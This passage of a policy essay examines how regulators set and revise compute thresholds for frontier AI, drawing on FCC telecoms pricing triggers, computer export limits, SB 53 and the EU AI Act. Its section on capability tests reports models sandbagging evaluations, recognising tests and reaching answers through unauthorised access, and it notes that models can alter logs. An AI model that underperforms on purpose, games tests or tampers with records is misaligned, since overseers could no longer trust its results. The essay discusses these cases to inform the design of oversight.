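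| Freedom gained | Trigger for the last link to a customer's building | Trigger for lines between exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial: discounts by contract, with the capped list price still on offer | Rivals in 50% of exchanges, or in exchanges that earn 65% of revenue | Rivals in 15% of exchanges, or in exchanges that earn 30% of revenue |
| Full: list prices may rise or fall without a cap | Rivals in 65% of exchanges, or in exchanges that earn 85% of revenue | Rivals in 50% of exchanges, or in exchanges that earn 65% of revenue |

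The FCC knew that the measure was weakest for the last link. A rival with equipment in an exchange often still leased the incumbent's line to the customer's building. The FCC predicted that rivals would lease these lines only for a time and then build their own. It called the measure "the best option available to us at this time".

The FCC told GAO that every incumbent that applied used the revenue version of the trigger. Business demand is so concentrated that a few exchanges can bring in most of the revenue. Verizon said that 8% of its exchanges produced more than 80% of demand. It won pricing freedom in the non-metropolitan part of West Virginia based on the revenues of 8 out of 97 exchanges. By late 2006, the four largest incumbents had some pricing freedom in 215 of 369 metropolitan areas, and full freedom for every type of line in 112.

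### What happened to prices

GAO studied 16 metropolitan areas, half with full freedom for the last link and half with partial freedom. It found a rival's line in about 6% of the buildings that needed at least one DS-1, a basic business line of about 1.5 megabits per second. It found one in 25% of the buildings that needed two or more DS-3s, which are about thirty times faster.

Among buildings with demand for a DS-3, rivals had reached 8.5% in the fully freed areas and 21% in the partly freed ones, even though the fully freed areas should have had the most competition. Among buildings that needed a DS-1 or more, the two shares were about equal, but only because a cable company had built a large fibre network in Norfolk, Virginia. Without Norfolk, the share in the fully freed areas falls from 5.9% to 3.4%.

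The incumbents called the data incomplete, and one suggested that the database missed 30% of rivals' connections. GAO answered that this would raise the overall share only to 8%. But GAO's own checks suggest that the gap could be wider. One rival gave GAO a list of 693 buildings, and the database contained only 289 of them. If the database had missed every rival's buildings at that rate, the true share would still be only about 14%.

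GAO then compared 1,152 list prices. Prices in fully freed areas were almost always higher than capped prices. Part of the difference arose because a separate industry agreement had lowered the caps by 3% in 2000 and 6.5% in each of the next three years. But list prices in the fully freed areas had also risen. Some increases made sense where the cap had held prices below cost, most likely in thinly populated districts. But GAO also found smaller increases in the dense districts.

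Few large customers paid list prices, so GAO also obtained average revenue figures from the incumbents. Average revenue for the last link had generally fallen since 2001, but by less in the fully freed areas. In 2005 it was higher in 27 fully freed areas than in 29 partly freed ones, and not statistically different from average revenue in areas still under the full cap. GAO had no data on costs, so it could not tell whether the higher prices were excessive.

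Verizon replied that the price its customers paid for a DS-1 had fallen by 5.28% a year between 2002 and 2006, after inflation. Access seekers, the rival carriers that need an incumbent's lines, said prices had risen where the caps had been removed. The FCC called this evidence inconclusive in 2012 and made no finding on whether prices were too high. The case against the triggers is therefore that they measured competition badly, though nobody proved how much that cost customers.

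### From the old proxy to the new one

In 2002, AT&T asked the FCC to withdraw the triggers. It was then a long-distance company and one of the largest buyers of special access. Three years later SBC, a regional Bell company, bought AT&T and took its name. The new AT&T defended the triggers, but the review that the old AT&T had requested continued for more than a decade after the change in position.

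| Step | Date | Time since AT&T's petition |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T petitions the FCC | October 2002 | – |
| FCC opens a review and invites companies to send data | January 2005 | 2 years 3 months |
| FCC asks for data on where rivals have lines, still voluntarily | October 2010 | 8 years |
| FCC suspends the triggers | August 2012 | 9 years 10 months |
| FCC orders companies to supply data | December 2012 | 10 years 2 months |
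| Last companies answer | February 2015 | 12 years 4 months |
| FCC proposes a new framework | May 2016 | 13 years 7 months |
| FCC adopts new rules | April 2017 | 14 years 6 months |

The suspension order found that the triggers overstated competition in some places and understated it in others. The Pensacola metropolitan area in Florida includes Jay, a farming town about 50 miles from the city. Jay has 0.37 businesses per square mile and Pensacola has about 100, but a grant of pricing freedom covered both. The triggers also counted equipment that AT&T said it had never used, because the rule required only that the equipment be in place. They did not count cable companies that were competing over networks that bypassed the incumbents' exchanges.

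The triggers were also not simple to apply. The rule did not specify which revenues to include, so Southwestern Bell left out individually priced contracts while Windstream included them. Two other companies used the wrong map of metropolitan areas. FCC staff would have had to examine each company's internal records to apply what was supposed to be a clear numerical test.

Two of the five commissioners dissented from the suspension. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Ajit Pai* criticized the majority for suspending the triggers before collecting the data. The majority answered that it had enough evidence to see that the old test was failing, but too little to design a replacement. Pai also suggested that rival lines were lacking because capped prices might have been too low to make building them profitable, which the majority thought less likely.

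The FCC hoped to finish in 2013 but needed four more years, partly because the White House budget office had to approve the questionnaire under a law that limits federal paperwork, and it required changes. The FCC's *Business Data Services in an Internet Protocol Environment* (2017) drew heavily on figures for 2013 and warned that no ideal dataset existed or could be collected at reasonable cost.

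The 2017 order ended price regulation for newer and faster services and for lines between exchanges, according to *The FCC Adopts New Framework For Business Data Services Regulation* (2017), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The FCC adopted a county test for the last link of the older DS-1 and DS-3 services. TelecomTV reported that a county passes if half its buildings are within half a mile of a location that a competitor serves, or if a cable company is present in 75% of its census blocks.

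This measure reflects actual competition more closely than the presence of equipment in an exchange does. But when half a county's buildings are near a rival's line, the other half lose price protection too. The FCC relied on its finding that even one nearby rival restrains prices over three to five years. It also noted that competitors earned $23 billion of the market's $45 billion in revenue in 2013, although it acknowledged in a footnote that their share includes revenue from lines they had leased from incumbents and resold.

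The commissioners still disagreed after the FCC had collected more data. Pai, who had dissented from the suspension in 2012, chaired the FCC in 2017 and voted for the new rules. Mignon Clyburn, who had voted for the suspension, dissented from the new rules.

A full assessment of every district was too expensive to repeat, so the FCC ended up using another proxy. It could have checked the first proxy much sooner by assessing a sample. AT&T and Qwest had proposed this, and GAO's study of 16 areas took only about a year. An AI regulator could likewise run thorough tests every year on a few models just above the compute threshold and a few just below it. If the models below are as dangerous as those above, the threshold needs to change.

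### Five tests for an AI measure

SB 53 sets out what the California Department of Technology should consider when it recommends new definitions. According to the department's page for public comments, developers should be able to find out as early as possible, ideally before training, whether the law covers them. The measure should be simple, and people other than the developer should be able to verify it. Experience with the FCC's triggers suggests that it should also be hard to avoid and closely related to the risk.

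| Measure | Known before training? | Simple? | Verifiable by outsiders? | Hard to avoid? | Close to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, by estimate | Fairly, with clear counting rules | Only roughly | Partly | Weakly, and less each year |
| Capability tests | No | No | With access to the model | Only if testers control the conditions | Yes |
| Distance from the best model | No | Yes, once everyone accepts a common scale | For released models | Partly | Shows rank, not danger |
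| Company revenue | Yes | Yes | Mostly, from accounts | Fairly | No |
| Research spending | Yes, from budgets | Less so, because firms classify costs differently | Partly, from accounts | Partly | Indirectly |

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Either proxy can be inaccurate, but lawmakers can reduce the error by setting different thresholds for different kinds of model. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order used 10^26 operations for general models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a much smaller model of that kind could be dangerous.

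Capability tests avoid the first of the two steps, but a developer gets the result only after training the model. California legislators tried to combine the two measures in SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. As methods improved, the second clause would have covered models trained with less and less compute.

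After companies objected, the legislature removed that clause and instead exempted models that cost $100 million or less to train. The exemption made no difference at first, because 10^26 operations already cost more than that. Over time, it would have narrowed coverage as the price of computing fell, whereas the removed clause would have widened coverage as the technology progressed. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halves. A developer can now use 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered, even if better methods have made a model of that size far more capable than before.

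A measure of distance would cover every model within a fixed margin of the best one. It suits California's stated aim of covering models "at the frontier", and nobody would have to keep adjusting a number. But a developer could not know in advance whether its model would be covered, since that would depend on what competitors released. The leader could also make its rivals look closer to the frontier, or bring them under the law, by holding back its best model. Dangerous models would also cease to be covered as better ones appeared.

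Thresholds based on revenue or research spending apply to a whole company, so a developer cannot escape them by dividing its work among several smaller models. They also cover models that a company uses only internally. Revenue is easier to verify. Research spending would also catch well-funded companies with almost no sales, but it would require rules on whether salaries, rented chips and failed training runs count. Without comparable rules, the FCC had trouble with individually priced contracts. Either measure works better for choosing which companies must report than for deciding which models are dangerous.

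### The EU's presumption and rebuttal

The EU's AI Act uses compute as a starting point and allows other evidence to override it. The Act's extra duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". A model is presumed to have these if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a figure the Commission can amend. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act lists seven criteria for designation, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, test results and the number of users.

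Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The developer may attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission finds these arguments insufficient, the duties apply.

This arrangement gives the burden of proof to the party that has the evidence. A developer with a large but weak model has a strong reason to hand over its test results. The developer of a dangerous model below 10^25 gains nothing by coming forward, so the Commission has to rely on its own information to find the model. The EU's system can therefore correct over-inclusion more easily than under-inclusion.

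Even above the threshold, the developer chooses which results to present. The Commission would be safer if it specified the tests and asked for every result, including unfavourable ones.

### Why developers disclose too little

Only the developer knows how much compute it used, how much of that went into reinforcement learning, what its unreleased models can do and how quickly its methods are improving. It keeps this secret so that competitors cannot work out its costs and methods. The FCC met the same obstacle when it asked for price indices in freed areas and no incumbent supplied them. Competitors told GAO that confidentiality agreements prevented them from revealing their own prices.

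Regulation adds another reason to withhold information. A company discloses less if it expects the regulator to use the information to tighten the rule, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer has found a way to build a frontier model with only 4 × 10^25. Publishing the figure would impress investors and be worth $10 million this year. But the regulator would then lower the threshold, and the new duties would cost the developer $30 million next year. If the developer stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the regulator finds out anyway. The developer values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

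| Choice | This year | Next year, at today's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | +$10 million | 0.9 × −$30 million = −$27 million | −$17 million |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 × −$30 million = −$5.4 million | −$5.4 million |

Silence is better by $11.6 million. More generally, let *B* be the immediate benefit of disclosure, *K* the cost of the tighter rule, *q* the chance of discovery, *d* the value today of a dollar next year, and *F* a fine for concealment. Disclosure pays only if

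B > d × [(1 − q) × K − q × F]

The chance of discovery would have to rise above 63% if there were no fine, or the fine would have to exceed about $64 million if the chance stayed at 20%. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation.

The figures are invented, and *K* may be small for some companies. McCandlish disclosed Anthropic's low compute use while the company was asking for a lower threshold. A developer may welcome a rule that costs its competitors more than it costs the developer, or one that it sincerely thinks is necessary.

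Telecoms regulation offers a partial remedy. Before 1991 the FCC set each large local company's prices from its reported costs, so a company that became more efficient had to lower its prices. Under the price cap, the yearly adjustment depended on the whole industry's productivity, so an efficient company could keep more of its savings. An AI regulator could similarly estimate progress from the average of all frontier developers. If one company's figure counted for a fifth of the average and its future costs rose in proportion, disclosure would cost it $5.4 million in present value, less than the $10 million it gained. But duties under a threshold don't rise in proportion, because a small change may leave a developer's duties untouched or impose all of them at once.

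### Getting the figures and checking them

The simplest remedy is to require the data. The FCC's voluntary requests produced useful but incomplete answers, and the FCC then made data collection compulsory. California's first review seems to have begun with the same weakness. The California Department of Technology invited comments until June 2026 through a voluntary form, said it might publish the responses with names attached, and told people not to submit confidential information. Developers could therefore give their opinion of the threshold, but not the confidential figures needed to test it.

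A standing duty to report data works better than a special data collection, because the questions and legal approvals are in place before anyone needs the answers. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing they used in training and give that information to the EU's AI Office on request. Legislators elsewhere could require a confidential filing for every major model, including those below the threshold, because otherwise a regulator would never see the models that show the threshold is too high.

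An auditor can then check the filing against chip records, electricity bills and cloud invoices. These checks catch false totals more easily than missing work. A developer might record a large experiment as unrelated research, or leave out a bigger model that generated the training data. The law has to define what counts before an auditor can find the figure wrong. Computer logs may also be unreliable if the models can alter them, as METR found when it investigated the Hugging Face breach.

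Outsiders can estimate a developer's compute without its permission, but small uncertainties matter near a threshold. Suppose they learn that a developer ran 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 90 days. At full speed, the chips would perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the real total might be 25% or 40% of that, which is 9.7 × 10^25 or 1.6 × 10^26. The first estimate is below the American threshold and the second is well above it. A regulator can use these estimates to choose whom to audit, but they are too rough to establish that a developer has broken the law.

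Penalties for false figures deter companies only when someone is likely to find the error, so regulators also need audits. Confidentiality reduces the commercial harm of answering honestly. The FCC promised it, and the public version of its 2012 order blacks out many company names, costs and market figures, so readers cannot check parts of the reasoning. Such secrecy is in tension with California's preference for measures that outsiders can verify. A workable compromise would let approved independent experts see the full figures and publish whether they agree with the regulator's calculation.

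Employees can reveal what companies leave out of formal filings. SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic dangers, but undercounting a training run may not look like such a danger. Legislators could extend the protection to anyone who reports false figures in a threshold filing.

### Test results that understate ability

Capability thresholds create a different reason to mislead. If a high score brings new duties, a developer benefits from a low one. It can lower the score without falsifying anything, by giving the model less time, fewer tools or only one attempt at each task. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on one attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten, since 1 − 0.9^10 is about 0.65. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, the model falls below it when the tester allows one attempt and above it when the tester allows ten.

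The model may also hold back during a test. Researchers have trained language models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary tests. In other experiments, models sometimes gave worse answers, without being told to, after learning that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. Developers and outside testers have also found that recent models often recognise when they are being tested. These experiments show that models can underperform, but not how often they do so in the tests that developers use for their own safety decisions. Models can also inflate their scores. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face to look for the answers.

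A regulator can reduce the problem by fixing the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget before the developer knows the result. Independent testers should also have enough access to train the model further on the dangerous task, since this often reveals abilities that ordinary questions miss. After release, the testers can compare the official score with what users get the model to do. A large difference would justify testing the model again, though it would not prove deception, since users find new techniques.

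## Who may move the line, and in what legal form

California's Department of Technology cannot change SB 53's 10^26 threshold, even if it concludes the number is wrong, because only the Legislature can amend the law. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Lawmakers have used or proposed several other arrangements for such limits.

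| Route | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can block | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute on an agency's advice (California's SB 53) | Department of Technology | Legislature and governor | Either house, or the governor by veto | About a year after the advice |
| State rule with board approval (California's vetoed SB 1047) | Government Operations Agency | The agency, with a board's consent | The board | Up to a year from formal notice |
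| Federal agency rule | The agency | The agency, often after White House review | Congress, by passing a law | Several months to several years |
| Delegated act (EU AI Act) | Commission | Commission | Parliament or Council | Three to six months after adoption |
| Formula (US merger notices) | Nobody | The formula | Congress, by passing a law | Automatic, once a year |
| Presidential decision with notice (US computer exports) | President | President | Congress, by passing a law | 180 days, later 60 |

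Courts can overturn a change made by any of these routes, though they have fewer grounds for overturning a statute.

### Advice to the California Legislature

SB 53's review clause, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the department to report by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, recommending whether and how to update three definitions. The stated aims are for "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones.

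The department must weigh five factors: early notice to developers; simplicity; verification by outsiders; input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies; and similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must also align its recommendation with any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. If Congress enacted the House draft with its 10^26 line, the department would need a reason based on those purposes to recommend a different line.

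The five factors do not include danger, so a department that follows its instructions will try to keep the threshold close to the most advanced models, whether or not less advanced models could do serious harm. If McCandlish is right about Anthropic's 2026 models, the department could even recommend a lower number or a different measure. It has this freedom because its recommendations do not change the threshold by themselves.

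The California Department of Technology said it would review only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. The Hugging Face breach, METR's findings and McCandlish's disclosure all became public later, so the comments don't cover these events, which tested the threshold most. The department can still consider the events because the clause requires it to assess recent evidence, but it will have to do so without public comment on them.

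California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing by 7 August 2026. The department had until 1 January to deliver its first report.

After that, a legislator has to introduce a bill, and a committee in either house can stop it. An ordinary California bill that passes in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill takes effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. On the ordinary timetable, the new threshold would take effect nineteen months after the end of the comment period. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a threshold that was right for the evidence of June 2026 would be about 5.7 times too high (3^(19/12)) when it took effect.

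The Legislature also has no duty to respond to the department. It may act first on advice from the experts whom Newsom convened in September, who reported in November through the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology. The main recommendations in the Governor's announcement include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. They do not include a new compute line. If the Legislature also adopted the experts' baseline standards for all AI companies, fewer duties would depend on where the line is.

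### The powers that California gave up

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required the Government Operations Agency to update two compute thresholds by regulation, one for training a model and a lower one for fine-tuning an existing model. The first regulations were due by 1 January 2027, with updates every year after that. If the agency failed to act, the original figures would have stayed in force.

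The aim was also different from SB 53's. The agency was to cover models that posed a significant risk of causing critical harm, and the first factor it had to consider was the amount of compute used to train models already identified as likely to cause such harm. Discovering a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations would therefore have been a direct argument for lowering the threshold.

A new Board of Frontier Models had to approve each regulation. Its nine members were to include people from the AI industry and the open-source community, experts on weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and two academics. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so it would have been hard to fill the industry seat with anyone from a leading developer.

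In practice, the agency could release models from the law much more easily than it could add them, because the bill exempted models that cost $100 million or less, and that figure could change only with inflation. At 2024 prices, a training run of 10^25 operations would have cost little more than $10 million, so the agency could have lowered the compute threshold to that level and brought in almost nobody.

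Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, gave advice on the next bill in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They warned that provisions for updating would probably drop out of California legislation unless somebody championed them. They cited SB 1047, writing that its final draft adjusted only for inflation. The text of SB 1047 contradicts that claim, but their prediction was largely right about SB 53.

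The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation each year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The Attorney General would have weighed almost the same five factors that the Department of Technology must weigh now, and would not have needed a board's approval. The 10^26 definition would have applied until the first regulation.

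The July text did limit the Attorney General's power to extend the law to more developers. If smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly, and only new legislation could bring them under the law. The Attorney General could have covered a rich company that trained a frontier model efficiently, but not a start-up whose older kind of model was equally dangerous.

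The amendments of 5 September replaced the power with the department's annual report. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists this replacement among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Those changes also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

Arnold and Bernardo had suggested ways to meet the usual objections to such a power. Companies fear sudden changes, so the law can fix the dates and procedure of each review. Legislators fear that an agency will stretch a law on extreme risks to cover everyday chatbots, so a purpose clause can restrict updates to, say, the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. If the agency lacks expertise, the law can give it staff, data and outside advisers. The July text had an annual date, a list of factors and a limit on scope, so it followed much of this advice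 when legislators removed the power.

A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, takes the opposite approach. Voters would let a new commission choose the test as well as the number. Training compute above 10^26 operations, "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation", is one of several tests of a company's size. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission's seven appointed members would also define the capability threshold that a company's systems must exceed.

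### Rules in New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a rulemaking office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls this authority broad. But *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary from the insurance publisher IRMI, describes it as a power to adopt rules that implement the Act's provisions.

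An agency with the power to implement a statute usually cannot rewrite its numbers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a regulation can clarify or interpret a statutory definition but generally cannot override it. New York's office could probably specify how developers count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or for a larger model that produced training data. Either choice could decide whether a model is above the line. Replacing 10^26 with 10^25 would be much harder to defend as implementation. New York agencies must normally allow at least 60 days for comments on a proposed rule, so a counting rule could be ready within months.

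Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. State agencies can make rules only within the power a statute gives them, and a standing committee of legislators reviews proposed rules and can block them by a three-fifths vote. To change the threshold, an Illinois agency would therefore need a clear grant of power from a statute and a committee that chose not to block the rule.

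The House draft copies California's definition, but three rival federal bills may leave more room to revise the threshold. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that they would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system for advanced AI, with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a company could face different federal and state thresholds. California's alignment rule would reduce the difference only if the federal definition suited SB 53's purposes.

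A federal regulator with power over the definition would ordinarily have to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them, publish the final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days for it to take effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. For a rule with large economic effects, review by a White House office typically adds several more months.

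Congress can shorten rulemaking by setting a deadline for the final rule, limiting the comment period or exempting the rule from White House review. An agency can also skip steps for "good cause". In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls exports, waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. But an exception for emergencies will not help much when training efficiency changes slowly and predictably, since the agency could have foreseen the need.

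### Europe's delegated act

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission makes these changes through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power that a law gives it.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states. It then sends the adopted act to Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this to six. Parliament can block the act by a majority of all its members, and the Council by a qualified majority of governments, but neither can amend it. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law in all 27 countries without anyone outside the Commission voting for it.

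If legislators do nothing, a proposed change to the threshold fails in California but takes effect in the EU. A company that opposes a lower threshold in the EU therefore has to persuade hundreds of members of the European Parliament, or enough member governments, to object within a fixed period.

Parliament or the Council can at any time revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act can change only the "non-essential" parts of a law. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to raise or lower the threshold and add capability benchmarks beside it, but not to put new duties on developers or regulate a different kind of product.

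The scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission's AI Office on which models pose systemic risk and how to test them, but it does not propose or approve new thresholds. If the panel issued several alerts about models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, that would be good evidence that the general threshold was too high.

According to Maldonado's comparison of the laws, the threshold was still 10^25 in late August 2026, two years after the Commission received the power to change it. The three-month wait is short, but it begins only after the Commission has adopted an act, and Article 51(3) sets no deadline for deciding whether one is necessary.

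### Leaving it to a formula

Some thresholds change without a decision. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the government before they complete it. In 1976 Congress set the main line at $15 million, and it stayed there for 24 years while the economy grew more than fivefold in money terms. In 2000 Congress raised it to $50 million and tied it to gross national product, the yearly output of the country's people and companies, from 2005 onward:

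threshold = $50 million × (latest annual output / output in the year to September 2003)

The Federal Trade Commission calculates, rounds and publishes the new threshold each January. The 2026 threshold is $133.9 million. Nobody proposes the change, and nobody can delay it by withholding evidence or asking for more comments.

California's SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation in a similar way. SB 53 does not adjust its $500 million revenue threshold, so inflation will slowly bring companies that are smaller in real terms under the heavier duties. A simple inflation formula would fix this.

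A formula for compute is harder to write. Suppose legislators want the line to follow a constant level of capability and expect training methods to improve threefold a year, so they write a law that starts the line at 10^26 and divides it by three each year. After three years the line is at 3.7 × 10^24. If methods actually improved twofold a year, the line should be at 1.25 × 10^25 and is 3.4 times too low. If they improved fivefold a year, it is 4.6 times too high. The error grows every year, and nothing in the formula corrects it.

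Legislators could use a measured rate of improvement in AI training instead of a guess, but the measurement would rest on figures from a few developers whose duties depended on the result. Merger law avoids this problem by using national output, which government statisticians calculate for many purposes and no merging company can noticeably change. A formula could still serve as the fallback when an agency misses its deadline. SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 would both have kept the old number in that case, which would have rewarded anyone who could delay the agency.

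### Thirty years of limits on computers

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the American limit on computer exports. From the early 1990s the government measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required licences to export the fastest ones. The limits applied to speed instead of total operations, but they also used computing power as a proxy for danger. Officials feared that foreign governments would use fast computers to design weapons and break codes.

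The threshold for a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS until 1994, when the Clinton administration raised it to 1,500. A new system in 1996 sorted countries into tiers. For a group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers and above 7,000 to civilian buyers.

Some members of Congress thought this was too lax. In late 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, so that officials could object. The President could raise that figure, but only after sending Congress a report with his reasons and waiting 180 days.

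| Notification limit (MTOPS) | Announced | In force | Increase over previous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | November 1997 | February 1998 | – |
| 6,500 | July 1999 | January 2000 | 3.3 times |
| 12,500 | February 2000 | August 2000 | 1.9 times |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | February 2001 | 2.2 times |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | March 2001 | 3.0 times |
| 190,000 | January 2002 | March 2002 | 2.2 times |

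Because of the waiting period, each limit was out of date by the time it took effect. Clinton announced the replacement for the 6,500 limit within weeks of that limit taking effect, and the replacement for the 12,500 limit in the same month that limit took effect. He announced the replacement for the 28,000 limit before it had even taken effect. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in time for the last two increases.

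In August 1999, Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer whose faster versions exceeded the first limit of 2,000 MTOPS. Apple advertised it as a supercomputer that the government would not let the company export freely. The administration had announced a higher limit in July, but the old one applied until January 2000.

Between February 1998 and March 2002 the limit rose 95-fold. A doubling of chip speed every 18 months would explain a six- to sevenfold rise. The rest probably reflected servers with many processors, which buyers could expand after delivery, and a change in what the government thought worth controlling. The General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, told Congress in 2001 that the administration had not adequately justified the increase to 85,000.

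MTOPS eventually failed as a unit, because a buyer could link many permitted machines into a system far above the limit and because it was a poor guide to how modern processors performed. *Legal Considerations* describes several years in which the controls were "ineffective at best". The President's power to change the number had not solved this problem, however often he used it, and in 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with another measure of speed.

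Almost everyone in the industry wanted these limits raised, but the law still delayed each of the first increases by about six months. Some of the companies affected by a proposal to lower an AI threshold would resist it. Congress also had less control during that delay than the European Parliament has over a delegated act. Since the Supreme Court struck down single-house vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to stop an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

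### When a change is too large for the agency

A law may let an agency adjust a rule without making clear by how much. The FCC ran into this problem with tariffs, which the Communications Act required carriers to file. In 1982 the FCC freed resellers from this requirement, and it later did the same for other non-dominant carriers. It relied on the Act's wording, which let it "modify" the requirement.

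In 1989 AT&T, which was still dominant and still filed tariffs, complained that MCI was breaking the law by not filing them. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that "modify" means to make a moderate change, and that the FCC had gone well beyond that by removing the Act's central duty for 40% of a major part of the industry. The FCC could still change the form and content of tariffs and the notice period, and perhaps even waive filing in limited circumstances. But the majority thought it very unlikely that Congress had used a word as modest as "modify" to let the agency decide whether an industry would have regulated rates at all.

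The three dissenters thought the FCC had used a flexible law sensibly, since tariffs existed to restrain companies with market power. The majority did not dispute the policy but held that only Congress could adopt it. The ruling came twelve years after the FCC had begun to apply the policy.

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress gave the FCC the power to forbear from applying regulatory duties. The FCC must forbear if a duty is not needed to keep charges reasonable and non-discriminatory or to protect consumers, and if forbearance serves the public interest. Companies can petition for forbearance, and the FCC must decide by a statutory deadline. In October 1996, the FCC used this power to end tariff filing by non-dominant long-distance carriers.

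An AI agency with the power to "update" a compute threshold could probably lawfully lower it from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25. Its position would be closer to the FCC's if it replaced compute with capability tests or exempted every company except the largest two. If legislators want an agency to be able to make such changes, they should list what it may change, which might include the number, how developers count compute, the kind of measure and the exemptions.

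### What federal courts now expect

Under the doctrine from *Chevron*, a 1984 case, courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means and follow the agency only as far as its reasoning persuades them.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the difference with electric motors. A federal law called for efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's figure as reasonable. Today the court might choose the reading it thinks is better, and the manufacturers would have a better chance of winning. A statute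 that used "frontier model" without saying who sets the number would invite the same kind of suit.

*Loper Bright* matters much less if Congress expressly tells an agency to define a term, but *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) can still be a problem. In that case, the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a licensing law that lets an agency set and update the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, and then a new kind of system reaches the frontier with very little compute. If the agency switches to a capability test, a sceptical court could hold that Congress had not clearly authorised such a large extension.

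Congress can address both doctrines with precise drafting, but it can also draft a power too narrowly. A power to change only the compute figure is clear but becomes nearly useless once compute stops tracking capability, while a power to regulate any dangerous AI is flexible but more open to legal challenge. The best protection is to list the specific changes allowed and state the purpose they must serve, much as Arnold and Bernardo recommended for California.

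Opponents could also argue that Congress had given away its lawmaking power, though this argument looks weaker now than it did in 2024. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the system under which the FCC sets how much carriers contribute to telephone and internet subsidies. The Court found that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance on what the money was for, even though it had not capped the amount. An AI law that stated the purpose of the threshold and the factors for changing it would probably pass the same test.

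### Why state agencies are in a different position

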